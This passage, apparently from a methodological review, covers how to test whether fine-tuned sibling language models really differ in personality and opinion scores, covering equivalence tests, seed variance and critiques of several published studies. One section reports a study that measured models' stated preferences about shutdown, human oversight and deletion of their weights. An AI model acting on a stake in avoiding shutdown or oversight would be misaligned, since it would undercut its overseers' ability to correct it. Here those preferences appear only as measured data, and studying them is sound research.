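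They also compared ways of dividing the same number of queries. With 50 shoppers, asking 20 paraphrases five times each detected the preference between sneakers and boots in 67% of trials for the 8B Mistral and 90% for the 32B Qwen3. Asking five paraphrases 20 times each detected it in 16% and 29%, respectively. The five-prompt limit exaggerates this contrast, but using more paraphrases also worked better in simulations with other allocations.

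### Many traits and many pairs

A Big Five comparison of two siblings involves five tests. If the tests are independent and the siblings are identical, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. Six siblings make 15 pairs and 75 tests, about four of which would be significant by chance.

Choosing the most interesting pair after seeing the scores makes it easier to mistake noise for a real difference. With an interaction SD of 0.30, the highest and lowest of six identical siblings would differ on average by 0.76 points with one prompt, and still by 0.17 points with 20.

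Holm's correction is a simple way to account for running many tests. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For five traits, the first two thresholds are 0.01 and 0.0125. For 75 tests, the first threshold is 0.00067, and the sign-flipping test can't produce a p-value that small with fewer than 12 prompts.

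A correction for multiple tests should count every comparison the researcher looked at, not just those in the paper. Choosing one trait and one pair of siblings in advance mostly avoids the multiple-testing problem. But correction doesn't help with a response bias, which can shift all five traits at once.

### Showing that two siblings are alike

Finding no significant difference between two siblings doesn't show that post-training left the trait unchanged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation will never detect anything. With one prompt and a standard error of 0.42, a test would usually find no significant difference between siblings half a point apart.

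Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that two siblings differ by a meaningful amount and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. In the usual method, two one-sided tests, one test checks whether A could be higher by the margin or more, and the other checks the same for B. The researcher concludes that the siblings are equivalent only if both possibilities are rejected. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions.

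*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two systems' ratings on a five-point scale. The ratings differed by 0.115 points, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, inside the equivalence margin of 0.25, so the paper called the systems equivalent.

With one prompt, the 90% interval for the difference between the siblings is ±0.70, so even an observed difference of zero could not establish equivalence within 0.25. With 20 prompts, the interval is ±0.16, and an observed difference smaller than about 0.09 would establish it.

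Two siblings can also differ by a statistically significant amount and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 models solved puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 passed the equivalence test after Holm's correction. A paired test on three of the puzzle types found a significant difference between the languages for four of the models, but the difference was never more than 4.8 points.

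The conclusion depends on the margin, so researchers should justify their choice and make it before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points for its main comparison of 28 pairs of models, and also reported the results for 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the narrowest margin its data support. For siblings, that margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. With a difference of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.095, the margin is 0.21, and readers can decide whether 0.21 points matter.

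### One training run or several

The tests above compare two particular sets of weights. They can support the claim that sibling A scores higher than sibling B, but the claim that dataset A makes models more extraverted than dataset B needs further evidence, because training involves chance. A number called the seed controls random choices such as the order of the examples and the starting values of new parameters, so a second run with the same data and another seed gives a different model.

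*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) distinguishes a recipe (base model, data, procedure and settings) from a run of that recipe and the checkpoint it produces. A published fine-tune is one sample of what its recipe can produce. The paper reports training one small language model many times to detect false statements. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the acceptable level and several scored close to chance, so the recipe rarely produces a model that scores near the average.

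Opinion scores seem to vary less. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, mixed in various proportions. They scored each resulting model from 0 to 1 by how often it sided with the Democratic majority. Over three seeds, the typical SD was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the base model and the sequence of training methods. In the most variable case, the difference between two runs of one recipe would have an SD of √2 × 0.076 = 0.11, so a gap of 0.1 between two datasets could easily come from the seeds. In the steadiest case, the same gap would be about six SDs. Every seed used the same training examples, and drawing new ones from the same source would probably add variation.

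Seeds can matter for subtler tendencies as well. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averages over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original fine-tunes. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but both leave most of the variation unexplained. Part of the mismatch may come from their use of a training method that needs less compute and, in one case, a smaller dataset.

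*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for the same small Llama model and data in the most extreme of its five-seed comparisons.

An interval calculated from one checkpoint doesn't include variation between training runs. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) used one seed to train a model on 2,000 examples and again on 2,348. The error score was 0.010 lower with the larger set, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. With three new seeds, the average scores were almost the same at both sizes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

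For a claim about recipes, the variance of the difference therefore includes an additional term, 2 × (run variance / number of runs per recipe). If the run SD is 0.15, one run per recipe and 20 prompts give a standard error of 0.23, compared with 0.095 for a claim about only the two checkpoints. With one run per recipe, adding prompts cannot reduce the standard error below 0.21. Five runs per recipe and the same 20 prompts reduce it to 0.13, if the prompts affect all runs of a recipe in the same way.

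A researcher can test for a difference between two recipes by reshuffling the training runs between them. With three runs of each, the runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways and the smallest p-value is about 0.03, so in practice the test needs at least four runs per recipe. Public fine-tunes usually come from a single run, so comparing them supports claims only about those releases.

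### A design for a small laboratory

A laboratory with two open-weight siblings of about 8 billion parameters could test for a 0.25-point difference on the Big Five as follows.

1. Write down the claim, the margin of 0.25 and the number of tests before collecting data. Use an inventory with balanced keying, such as the 60-item BFI-2, and treat its items as fixed.
2. Run a pilot with eight independently written instructions. Ask each item in a fresh conversation, give both siblings the same system prompt, and ask everything in both option orders.
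3. Average the two orders for each instruction, subtract B's score from A's, and calculate the SD of the eight differences. This figure already includes the interaction and the sampling error, so no elaborate statistical model is necessary. It is rough, and the true SD could be anywhere from two thirds of it to twice as large.
4. Work out the number of instructions. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at Holm's strictest threshold for five traits, it is about (3.4 × SD / gap)². An SD of 0.42 and a gap of 0.25 give about 33, so 35 leaves a little room.
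5. Run the full set. With five draws per question, 60 items, 35 instructions, two orders and two siblings make 42,000 very short answers. Reading option probabilities instead of sampling cuts this to 8,400 queries, provided the siblings put nearly all their probability on the listed options.
6. For each trait, report the average difference, its 95% interval, the sign-flipping p-value after Holm's correction, and the narrowest margin for equivalence. Report the two option orders separately as well, because an average can hide a reversal. When Liu and colleagues reversed the options, the effect of their training data changed direction in most cases.
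7. Repeat the comparison with both siblings in A's chat template and then both in B's, if the claim is about the weights and not the released products.

To support a claim about training data, the laboratory would need at least four runs of each recipe. It would average each run's scores over all instructions before comparing the recipes.

Suppose the 35 differences in extraversion average 0.15 with an SD of 0.42. The standard error is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.29. The p-value is about 0.04, above Holm's first threshold of 0.01. The narrowest margin that would establish equivalence is 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 chosen in advance. The laboratory should report that it has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 140 instructions, the standard error would be half as large. If the average stayed at 0.15, the siblings would then be detectably different but also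 equivalent within 0.25.

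## Do publicly released fine-tunes of one base differ by more than the noise?

Researchers who compare public fine-tunes can't retrain them or choose their data, so the result depends heavily on how they ask the questions. In an early example, *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) gave two personality tests to 12 open models and concluded that each has a distinct personality. Their selection includes some fine-tunes of the same base, although they weren't looking for these.

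### Five siblings among twelve models

The team used two tests, the BFI-44 and the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI). The MBTI sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices: extraversion or introversion (E or I), sensing or intuition (S or N), thinking or feeling (T or F), and judging or perceiving (J or P). The official MBTI costs about $60 a sitting, and the team needed around 20,000 sittings, so they used a free 60-question version from the website 16Personalities. They asked each question separately, at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.7, and repeated both tests.

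The paper gives each model a base label, but the labels refer to model families rather than particular weights. Four models have the label "Mistral" and four have "Llama-2". Only five of these eight are siblings:

- Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, Intel's NeuralChat and the uncensored Dolphin 2.1 come from the 7B Mistral base.
- Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B v1.5 come from the 7B Llama 2 base.

Llama 2 13B Chat has a base of its own. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. It has 46.7 billion parameters, so it can't be a fine-tune of a 7-billion-parameter model. SOLAR is the easiest to misclassify, because it is labeled "Llama-2" and La Cava and Tagarelli describe it as built on Llama 2 7B, but they also report that its developers started from Mistral 7B's weights. Those developers then enlarged the network to 10.7 billion parameters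 by repeating some of its layers, so SOLAR is related to the Mistral models but isn't a fine-tune of the same base.

### Mostly the same personality type

At a temperature of 0.01, the most common MBTI result was ENFJ, and every model's type ended in J. The models with other types included Mistral (ESFJ), Mixtral (INFJ) and Vicuna (ENTJ), each one letter away from ENFJ. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that each model has a distinct personality.

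La Cava and Tagarelli point out that ENFJ is rare in people and compare it to the character of a teacher, which would suit an assistant. A tendency to agree with statements could also help explain the result. By content, seven of the 60 statements point to extraversion and five to introversion, and intuition, feeling and judging have similar majorities. If the website weights its statements equally, anyone who agrees with all of them will come out as ENFJ. This tendency can't fully explain the result, because most of the models scored low on the BFI's neuroticism scale, where agreement raises the score on most items. But it could decide a letter when a model is close to the dividing line.

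The siblings' types also changed with the test conditions. In a second experiment, the team told each model to play one of the 16 types. At the low temperature, Vicuna changed from its default of ENTJ to ENFJ, the default of its sibling Llama 2 7B Chat, whichever type the team described. Mistral stayed ESFJ under every description at the low temperature, but at 0.7 it came out more often as ENFJ. The one-letter differences between siblings are therefore no larger than the changes within one sibling.

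### The gaps in openness

BFI scores are more informative because they have no cutoffs. The paper shows them mainly in charts and gives only a few as numbers, but readers can calculate some of the others from its tables of percentage changes. Openness is the only trait with a numerical score for all five siblings.

| Model | Openness at temperature 0.01 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.5 | Printed |
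| Dolphin | 4.0 | Printed |
| NeuralChat | 3.8 | Recovered |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.7 | Printed |
| Vicuna | 3.2 at most | Upper limit |

When the team told NeuralChat to be open, its score rose by 18.4%, 21.1% or 23.7%, depending on the role they gave it. If its answers are the same in every run, its score on a ten-item scale can only change in steps of 0.1, and only a starting score of 3.8 fits all three increases. Vicuna's score rose by 56.2% in one role. Since scores can't exceed 5, it must have started at about 3.2 or lower.

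Among the Mistral siblings, the gaps are therefore 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points. Llama 2 7B Chat scores at least 1.5 points above Vicuna.

The repeated runs can't show whether these gaps exceed the noise. They capture the randomness of sampling, which is close to zero at a temperature of 0.01. The team also shuffled the questions, but this can't have mattered much because they asked each one separately. They used one wording and one option order, and gave each model its own chat template. They don't report how many answers were unusable.

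Ma and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the missing noise. They reworded a 50-item inventory in ten ways, and its openness scale has ten items, like the BFI's. Across wordings, the openness score had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.23 for Llama 3 8B. If rewording shifted two siblings' scores as independently as it shifted those two models' scores, a gap measured with one wording would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 and would need to be about 0.7 points to be significant. The gaps of 0.2 and 0.5 fall short, and the gap of 0.7 between Mistral and NeuralChat is borderline even before correcting for the three comparisons. Siblings' scores probably shift partly together, which would lower the threshold, but changing the option order would add noise that this calculation leaves out.

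The gap between Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna is well above the threshold, and response bias is unlikely to explain it. The BFI's openness score shifts by 60% of any response bias, so the two models' biases would have to differ by at least 2.5 points on a five-point scale to produce the gap. Option order is a more serious concern. When Gupta and colleagues reversed the answer scale for the same Llama model, its openness score moved by up to 0.48 points under prompts that listed the options, as the prompt in this comparison did. If Llama's score dropped by that much and Vicuna's did not change, the gap would still be about one point.

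Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.7 also lowered Llama's openness by 10% and raised Vicuna's by 10%, which narrows the gap by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Vicuna's neuroticism rose by 35%, the largest change in any of the 12 models, and its agreeableness fell by 17%. Llama and Vicuna probably do answer the openness items differently. But a model that chose options at random, or always chose the middle one, would score 3, so Vicuna's low score may not mean that it describes itself as incurious.

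Changing the questionnaire can affect a comparison as much as rewording it. In Ma and colleagues' results, Qwen scored 0.4 points above Llama 3 8B on openness with the 50-item inventory, 0.06 above with the 120-item one, and 0.55 below in the open-ended format. Which model scored higher depended on the method, even though the two don't share a base.

### Following a persona

The Mistral siblings differed most in how well they played an assigned personality. At the low temperature, Dolphin matched the requested MBTI type 65% of the time and NeuralChat 58%. Mistral matched it 6% of the time, the same rate a model would get by giving one type for all 16 requests. Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna also scored 6%.

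In the peer-reviewed version, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) add that these accuracies vary widely because playing a type is difficult, not because the measurement is unreliable. Their repeated runs support this only for the wording they used.

Mistral's result may have a technical cause. In the BFI version of the experiment, the team told the models to be high in one trait, first alone and then combined with three professions. Mistral's score changed by 0.0% in all 20 cases at the low temperature. This would happen if the description never reached the model, for example because its chat template had no place for a system prompt. The team instead concluded that Mistral is "closed-minded". Printing the full input each model received would show whether the description was included.

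They credit NeuralChat's success to better training data and a DPO stage, and Dolphin's to its lack of safety training and to datasets meant to increase creativity and empathy. Each of these models differs from Mistral in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. They also cite the page for Dolphin 2.2.1 when describing its data, but they tested version 2.1.

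### Five ways to ask about a preference

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Jason Hung varied the question format much more. The study, a preprint from a research sprint in August 2026, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, human oversight and losing its memory between conversations. These are preferences and not personality traits, but the result is a profile much like that of a value survey. Hung put every outcome to every model five times in each of five formats:

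- Choose between two described outcomes.
- Collect points in a game where one option also brings the outcome, at an intensity given in numbers.
- Play the same game with the intensity given in words.
- State an exchange rate between two outcomes.
- Predict which of two outcomes it is about to choose.

Hung put the scores from each model and format on a common scale, so the study compares how models rank the outcomes, not the overall strength of their preferences. He then used generalisability theory to separate stable differences between models from those that depend on the format. For example, a difference is stable if one model ranks human oversight higher than the others do in every format, and format-dependent if it does so only in the points games. The stable differences had a variance of 0.0279 and the format-dependent differences 0.1963, so format-dependent differences made up 87.6%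 of their combined variance (0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279)).

Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence on format. To estimate how much, Hung simulated 200 studies in which all five formats measured the same preferences. The format-dependent share averaged 27.8%, exceeded 36.5% in only one study in twenty, and never exceeded 44.2%. This share also depends on how much the simulated models differ from one another, which the paper doesn't specify. If they differed more than the real ones, the simulated shares are too low. Even so, the real share, 87.6%, is far above them, and it stayed between 78% and 93% when any single model or format was left out.

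The generalisability coefficient for a model's profile was 0.348 with five formats and five repeats. With one format and one repeat, it would be 0.051, so about a twentieth of the variance in the profiles would recur with a new format. Adding formats helps much more than adding repeats, but reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. That projection treats formats as random draws from a large pool, but the five in the study fall into groups. Choosing an outcome and predicting that choice gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points games also agreed well (0.86). The pairwise choices and the points games hardly agreed, with correlations of 0.01 and −0.29. Adding more versions of one kind of question would therefore help less than the projection implies.

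Some preferences were much more stable than others. The coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.77 for receiving criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory. A single coefficient for a whole questionnaire can hide these differences.

The 87.6% shouldn't be applied directly to the BFI, because stating an exchange rate and choosing between two outcomes are different tasks, while a reworded BFI item is still the same task. Hung used one wording per format, so the study doesn't measure the effect of wording. It is better evidence against claims that go beyond the format tested, such as "Vicuna is less open than Llama 2 Chat", than against narrower claims such as "Vicuna scores lower on the BFI's openness scale".

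### Why Llama and Hermes settle nothing

Hung deliberately included one pair of fine-tunes of the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes 3. He predicted that the two would disagree because preferences would follow post-training rather than the base weights. Their profiles correlated at 0.05. Llama's profile correlated much more strongly with those of unrelated models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.60) and GLM-5.2 (0.58).

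The unusable answers make this result very hard to interpret.

| Model | Usable | Refused | Malformed | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| Hermes 3 | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| The other five models | 98.5–100% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.9% | 0–0.8% |

The "cut off" column overlaps with the others because a reply can hit the length limit and still contain an answer. Before the main study, Hung screened all eight models with 50 questions to check that they would engage. Hermes passed because the screen tested for refusals, and Hermes rarely refuses. Its answers mostly failed for other reasons.

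The variance analysis needs a score for every combination of model, outcome, format and repeat, so it excluded Hermes, Claude and Llama. Hermes was missing 30.4% of its scores and Claude 10.4%. Llama was missing only about five of its 375, and a method that tolerates gaps could have included it. As a result, the 87.6% and the coefficient come from five models with five different bases and are not direct evidence about the siblings.

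The remaining result, a correlation of 0.05, has three problems. First, it is based on 15 outcomes. Even if those were independent and perfectly measured, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.47 to 0.55.

Second, Hermes's profile correlated weakly with every other model's. Its highest correlation was 0.26, and its average with the six models other than Llama was 0.16. A profile that is mostly noise would have correlations this low whatever Hermes's preferences were. Hung acknowledges the problem and calls the result consistent with his prediction but not proof of it.

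The third problem would remain even with complete data. The profiles include everything the models have in common, such as a general preference for engaging work over shutdown. By a rough calculation from Hung's variance estimates, in a profile averaged over formats and repeats, the part that all models share has a variance of about 0.251 and the part specific to one model has about 0.080. Two unrelated models should therefore correlate at about 0.251/(0.251 + 0.080) = 0.76, and the five models in the main analysis correlated at 0.62 to 0.95. A high correlation between siblings would thus have been weak evidence that they inherited their preferences from the base. To test for inheritance, a researcher should first subtract the average profile of the other models, then check whether what remains is similar in the two siblings.

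A researcher could also use the saved responses to check the noise, by correlating Hermes's profile from some of the five repeats with its profile from the rest. If that correlation is low, Hermes's profile can't be expected to correlate highly with Llama's. Answering the question properly requires new data, collected with a higher length limit and several wordings of each format.

### Other comparisons of released models

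*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether safety training makes a personality harder to instil. It compares the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with "uncensored" variants, which refuse less. Developers often make such variants from the instruct model itself, so a variant may be a fine-tune of the model it is compared with rather than a separate fine-tune of the same base. The team trained the models on personal essays, told them to play one of 32 personality profiles, and gave them the IPIP-NEO to see whether the scores matched. The study therefore compares how well the models take on assigned personalities, not their default ones.

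The team first tested three prompts adapted from earlier studies, which asked for answers as numbers, phrases or letters. Training on essays reduced the variance of the answers under all three. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from between 1.65 and 1.88 to between 1.40 and 1.44. The team concluded that the prompt format hardly matters after fine-tuning and used only the numbered version from then on. But two prompts that give the same variance can still produce average scores a full point apart.

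The lower variance may not indicate reliability. Rajput and colleagues calculated it across the 32 profiles, so a model that ignored its assigned profile and always answered the same way would appear more stable. The trained models played the profiles poorly. None matched all five traits for more than 2 of the 32 profiles, while guessing would match one. The team also dropped the 6% to 10% of answers that were unusable.

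*Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) gave five questionnaires to the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and to two OpenAI models. It treats the Llama models as similar systems with small changes, but Meta released each with its own base weights, so this is close to a comparison of fine-tunes of one base but not quite one. Agreeableness and neuroticism were comparable across all five models on the BFI, while other questionnaires showed gaps. Whether two models appear to differ can therefore depend on the questionnaire.

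The table covers the comparisons that include siblings or possible siblings.

| Study | Models | Wordings | Option orders | Unusable answers reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Mistral 7B Instruct, NeuralChat, Dolphin | 1 | 1 | No | Openness gaps of 0.2 to 0.7, mostly within plausible noise |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna | 1 | 1 | No | Openness gap of at least 1.5, probably more than wording noise |
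| Hung | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Hermes 3 | 1 in each of 5 formats | No reversal reported | Yes, by model and type | Correlation of 0.05, uninterpretable |
| Rajput and colleagues | Instruct and uncensored versions of three models | 1, after trying 3 | 1 | Overall rate only | Tests assigned profiles, not default scores |

None of these comparisons tested the siblings' default scores with several wordings and both option orders, though other comparisons may exist. Only the gap between two 2023 models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna, looks too large to be explained by wording noise, and the noise estimate comes from other models. The models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so repeating the BFI with 20 or 30 wordings in both orders would take little compute.

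The evidence is firmer that released fine-tunes of one base differ in how often they give a usable answer. Over 1,425 questions each, Hermes gave one 37% of the time and Llama 91%, a gap far too large to be sampling error. The two Mistral fine-tunes in the Political Compass study also differed in how readily they complied. These differences also depend on the set-up, since a higher length limit would probably have made some of Hermes's replies usable. But they are large enough to distort a comparison of traits, so researchers should measure them first.

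## Do differences exceed the noise when the training steps are known?

Researchers who fine-tune the models themselves know exactly how the training differed, and they can repeat it to see how much a score varies by chance. They can also choose how strong the difference should be, from training meant to produce a trait to training on data that contain no opinions. The effects of weaker training are harder to distinguish from noise.

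### Training aimed at a trait

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models towards the high or low end of each Big Five trait. They first fine-tuned one "expert" model per trait on 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose trait scores were known. They then used each expert to steer another model's replies in everyday conversations, adding a multiple of the expert's raw token scores to the other model's at every token. This produced 100,000 replies, with 10,000 for each end of each trait. The high and low replies answer the same opening lines, so a variant trained on the high replies and one trained on the low replies differ in little besides how their data express the trait.

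Both SFT and DPO on these replies produced more pronounced traits than prompting did on the BFI and IPIP-NEO. The training data contain no questionnaire items. Many earlier studies had described a trait to the model in words from the questionnaire they then used to test it, which makes a high score easy to get. But the steering was imperfect, as a classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80% of the experts' texts, where guessing would give 50%.

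Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *More Than Just Style* to compare a trained difference with noise. They used the thinking–feeling scale of the MBTI, on which "thinking" stands for logic and consistency and "feeling" for personal values and concern for others. They had 12,159 pairs of responses, each with one thinking response and one feeling response. Using DPO, they trained a Thinking variant of each model to prefer the thinking responses and a Feeling variant to prefer the feeling responses. They then asked 46 questions, each with a thinking answer and a feeling answer. The table shows the number of feeling answers, converted from their percentages.

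| Model | Original | Thinking variant | Feeling variant | Gap from training | Gap from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 | 18 | 38 | 20 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18 | 14 | 25 | 11 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 18 | 27 | 9 | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 | 19 | 26 | 7 | 43 |

All eight variants moved in the intended direction, but in three of the four models the Thinking variant gave only two to four fewer feeling answers than the original. A sign test over the items can't detect a change this small. Even if every changed answer moved the same way, four changes would give *p* = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. The gaps between the two variants are larger. The smallest, seven items, could give a *p* of 0.016 at best, and the other three could give one below 0.005.

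Those p-values account for the choice of items but not for their wording, and the team used only one wording. Ma and colleagues' ten rewordings of another questionnaire give a rough estimate of how much wording matters. Across them, Qwen 2.5 7B's trait scores had an average standard deviation of 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If rewording moved two siblings independently by that much, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The gap that training produced is 15 points in Qwen 2.5 7B, or about one standard deviation, and 43 points in Llama 3.2 3B, or about three. This comparison may be too strict, because siblings probably share part of any wording effect. Still, training aimed directly at a trait produced a clear difference in Llama and a doubtful one in Qwen.

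The last column shows how two sentences of instruction affected the original models. Telling a model to decide by empathy and personal values, or by objective logic, changed the questionnaire results two to six times as much as training did. Li and colleagues found that training had a larger effect than prompting. The strength of the training may explain the disagreement. *More Than Just Style* set DPO's β to 1.0, while a common choice is 0.1, and a higher β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

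### A small share of the variance

A difference between siblings can be real and still account for very little of the variation in their answers. The two Qwen 2.5 7B variants gave feeling answers to 41% and 57% of the questions, but which variant answered explains only about 2% of the variance in their 92 pooled answers. The rest comes mostly from the questions, since both variants give a feeling answer to some and a thinking answer to others. For the Llama 3.2 3B variants, which variant answered explains 20% of the variance.

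A study could find that differences between models make up only a few per cent of the variance in answers, and also that post-training shifts scores in a consistent direction. These findings are compatible because the percentage describes single answers. Averaging over many items reduces the effect of variation between items but preserves the shift, as long as both fine-tunes answer the same items. If the percentage is low, however, a short scale with a single wording will probably miss the difference.

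### Do the variants also behave differently?

*More Than Just Style* also tests the variants on decisions, including a choice between two slot machines. In all four models, the Thinking variants chose the machine with fewer earlier results more often than the Feeling variants did, and all four differences remained significant after Holm's correction. But as the paper describes the task, machine A has one earlier result and machine B has three, so a preference for the less-tested machine and a habit of answering "A" would produce the same data.

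In the lottery task, Feeling variants seemed to take more risks in three of the four models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the Feeling variant chose the lottery with the more variable payoff 19 percentage points more often than the Thinking variant. It also chose lottery B 53 points more often (91% against 38%). If risk alone had driven the choices, the first gap would be at least as large as the second. In all four models, the Feeling variant leaned further towards B than the original did, and the Thinking variant leaned towards A. This doesn't prove that the variants have a habit of choosing a particular label, because the B lotteries may differ from the A lotteries in some other way that appeals to one variant. Showing every pair in both orders would determine whether they have such a habit.

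Tasks with words as options are safer evidence. When someone recommended a film, the model could accept, reject or ask for more information. The Feeling variants asked more often in all four models, by 69, 64, 10 and 3 percentage points, and the three largest differences were significant. On travel proposals, only the Llama 3.2 3B variants differed significantly. Across the slot machine, lottery, film and travel tasks, the model with the widest questionnaire gap had four significant differences between its variants, and the model with the narrowest had one. Four models are too few to establish a link, but the questionnaire gap seems to reflect how strongly the training affected each model.

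Answer format also complicated the comparison. In a task about whether a speaker believes a statement, the Feeling variant of Llama 3.1 8B answered "uncertain" 96% of the time, compared with 79% for the original. The prompt asked for only a label, but the Feeling variant added an explanation to 932 of its 1,009 answers. On the 75 statements where the original and both variants gave only a label, the Feeling variant answered "uncertain" 37 times and the original 36 times. Those 75 statements may be unusual, but it is hard to separate a difference in judgement from a difference in how the two models reply.

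When a prompt contradicted the training, the questionnaire answers followed the prompt. With an instruction to favour logic, the Feeling variants of the three models tested gave between one and six feeling answers out of 46, fewer than the original models gave without any instruction. The opposite instruction had the opposite effect on the Thinking variants. On the decision and interpretation tasks, the team concluded that trained tendencies usually persist under an opposing prompt, because the shift from the original model kept its direction in 102 of 138 comparisons. In the published tables, one of the two shifts being compared was zero in 26 of those 102, which the team counted as persistence. Of the other 112 comparisons, 68% kept their direction. That is more than expected by chance if the comparisons were independent, but many of them come from related tasks. A questionnaire given under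 one system prompt may therefore be of little use for comparing sibling models that people will use under another.

### Does training make scores steadier?

Comparisons between fine-tunes would be easier if fine-tuning made models less sensitive to wording. Rajput and colleagues concluded that it does, because training on essays reduced the spread of answers over their 32 assigned personalities under each of three prompts. They call this spread a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. It is more likely a variance, because it reached 1.91 before training, and a standard deviation that large on a five-point scale would mean that nearly every answer was a 1 or a 5.

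But each figure comes from a single prompt, so comparing the three prompts is a fairer test. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference in spread between prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which supports the conclusion. For Gemma 2 2B, this difference rose from 0.13 to 0.18. When the team also put questionnaire items into the training data, it rose for Gemma 7B as well, from 0.14 to 0.23. The team trained each version once, so some of these changes may be chance. They also don't show whether the average scores varied less between prompts.

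### From base model to instruct model

A base model and its instruct version differ by far more training than the variants above, but the difference between them is harder to measure. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues gave survey questions with numbered options to three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In every set of questions, each base model chose option 1 at least 94.9% of the time. Comparing them with the instruct versions would mainly have measured whether a model had learned to use the list of options, so they left the base models' opinions out of the analysis.

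Instead, they compared the instruct versions with base models they had trained on a balanced set of opinions, half typical of one group and half of another. The groups differed by party (Democrats and Republicans), education or religion. A score of 0.5 means that a model sides with both groups equally often. On questions outside their training data, the balanced models were on average 0.079 away from 0.5. The released instruct models were 0.143 away, so they leaned more. When the same instruct models reasoned before answering, the distance grew to 0.207. Reasoning added 0.064, the same as the difference between the instruct models and the balanced ones.

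A second comparison showed no difference beyond the noise. The team trained both the base and the instruct versions on the same opinions with SFT. Averaged over the three families, the two groups' scores then differed by 0.02 on average. Seed variation in the team's repeated training runs from the base models suggests that the averages would differ by about that much even if the starting point made no difference. SFT on the opinions was enough to remove any visible effect of the developers' own post-training on answers to these questions. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the starting point still had a visible effect.

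### Changing the share of opinions in the data

The same study has the best-controlled comparison of sibling models here. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which two groups' majority answers differ, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They set some aside and had a model write 25 paraphrases of each of the others. Then they built 11 training sets, raising the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and keeping everything else the same.

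They trained on each set in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from the model and reinforces the better-rewarded ones. Any stages before the last used balanced data, so siblings differed only in the last stage.

The score is the number of answers matching the Democratic majority, divided by the number matching either party's majority. Three training runs with different seeds give an estimate of chance variation. The last column shows that estimate converted to the standard deviation of the difference in score between two runs on the same data.

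| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Democratic share in the last stage | Scores | Gap | SD from seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40% and 60% | 0.26 and 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| SFT, DPO | 40% and 60% | 0.24 and 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| SFT, GRPO | 40% and 60% | 0.24 and 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
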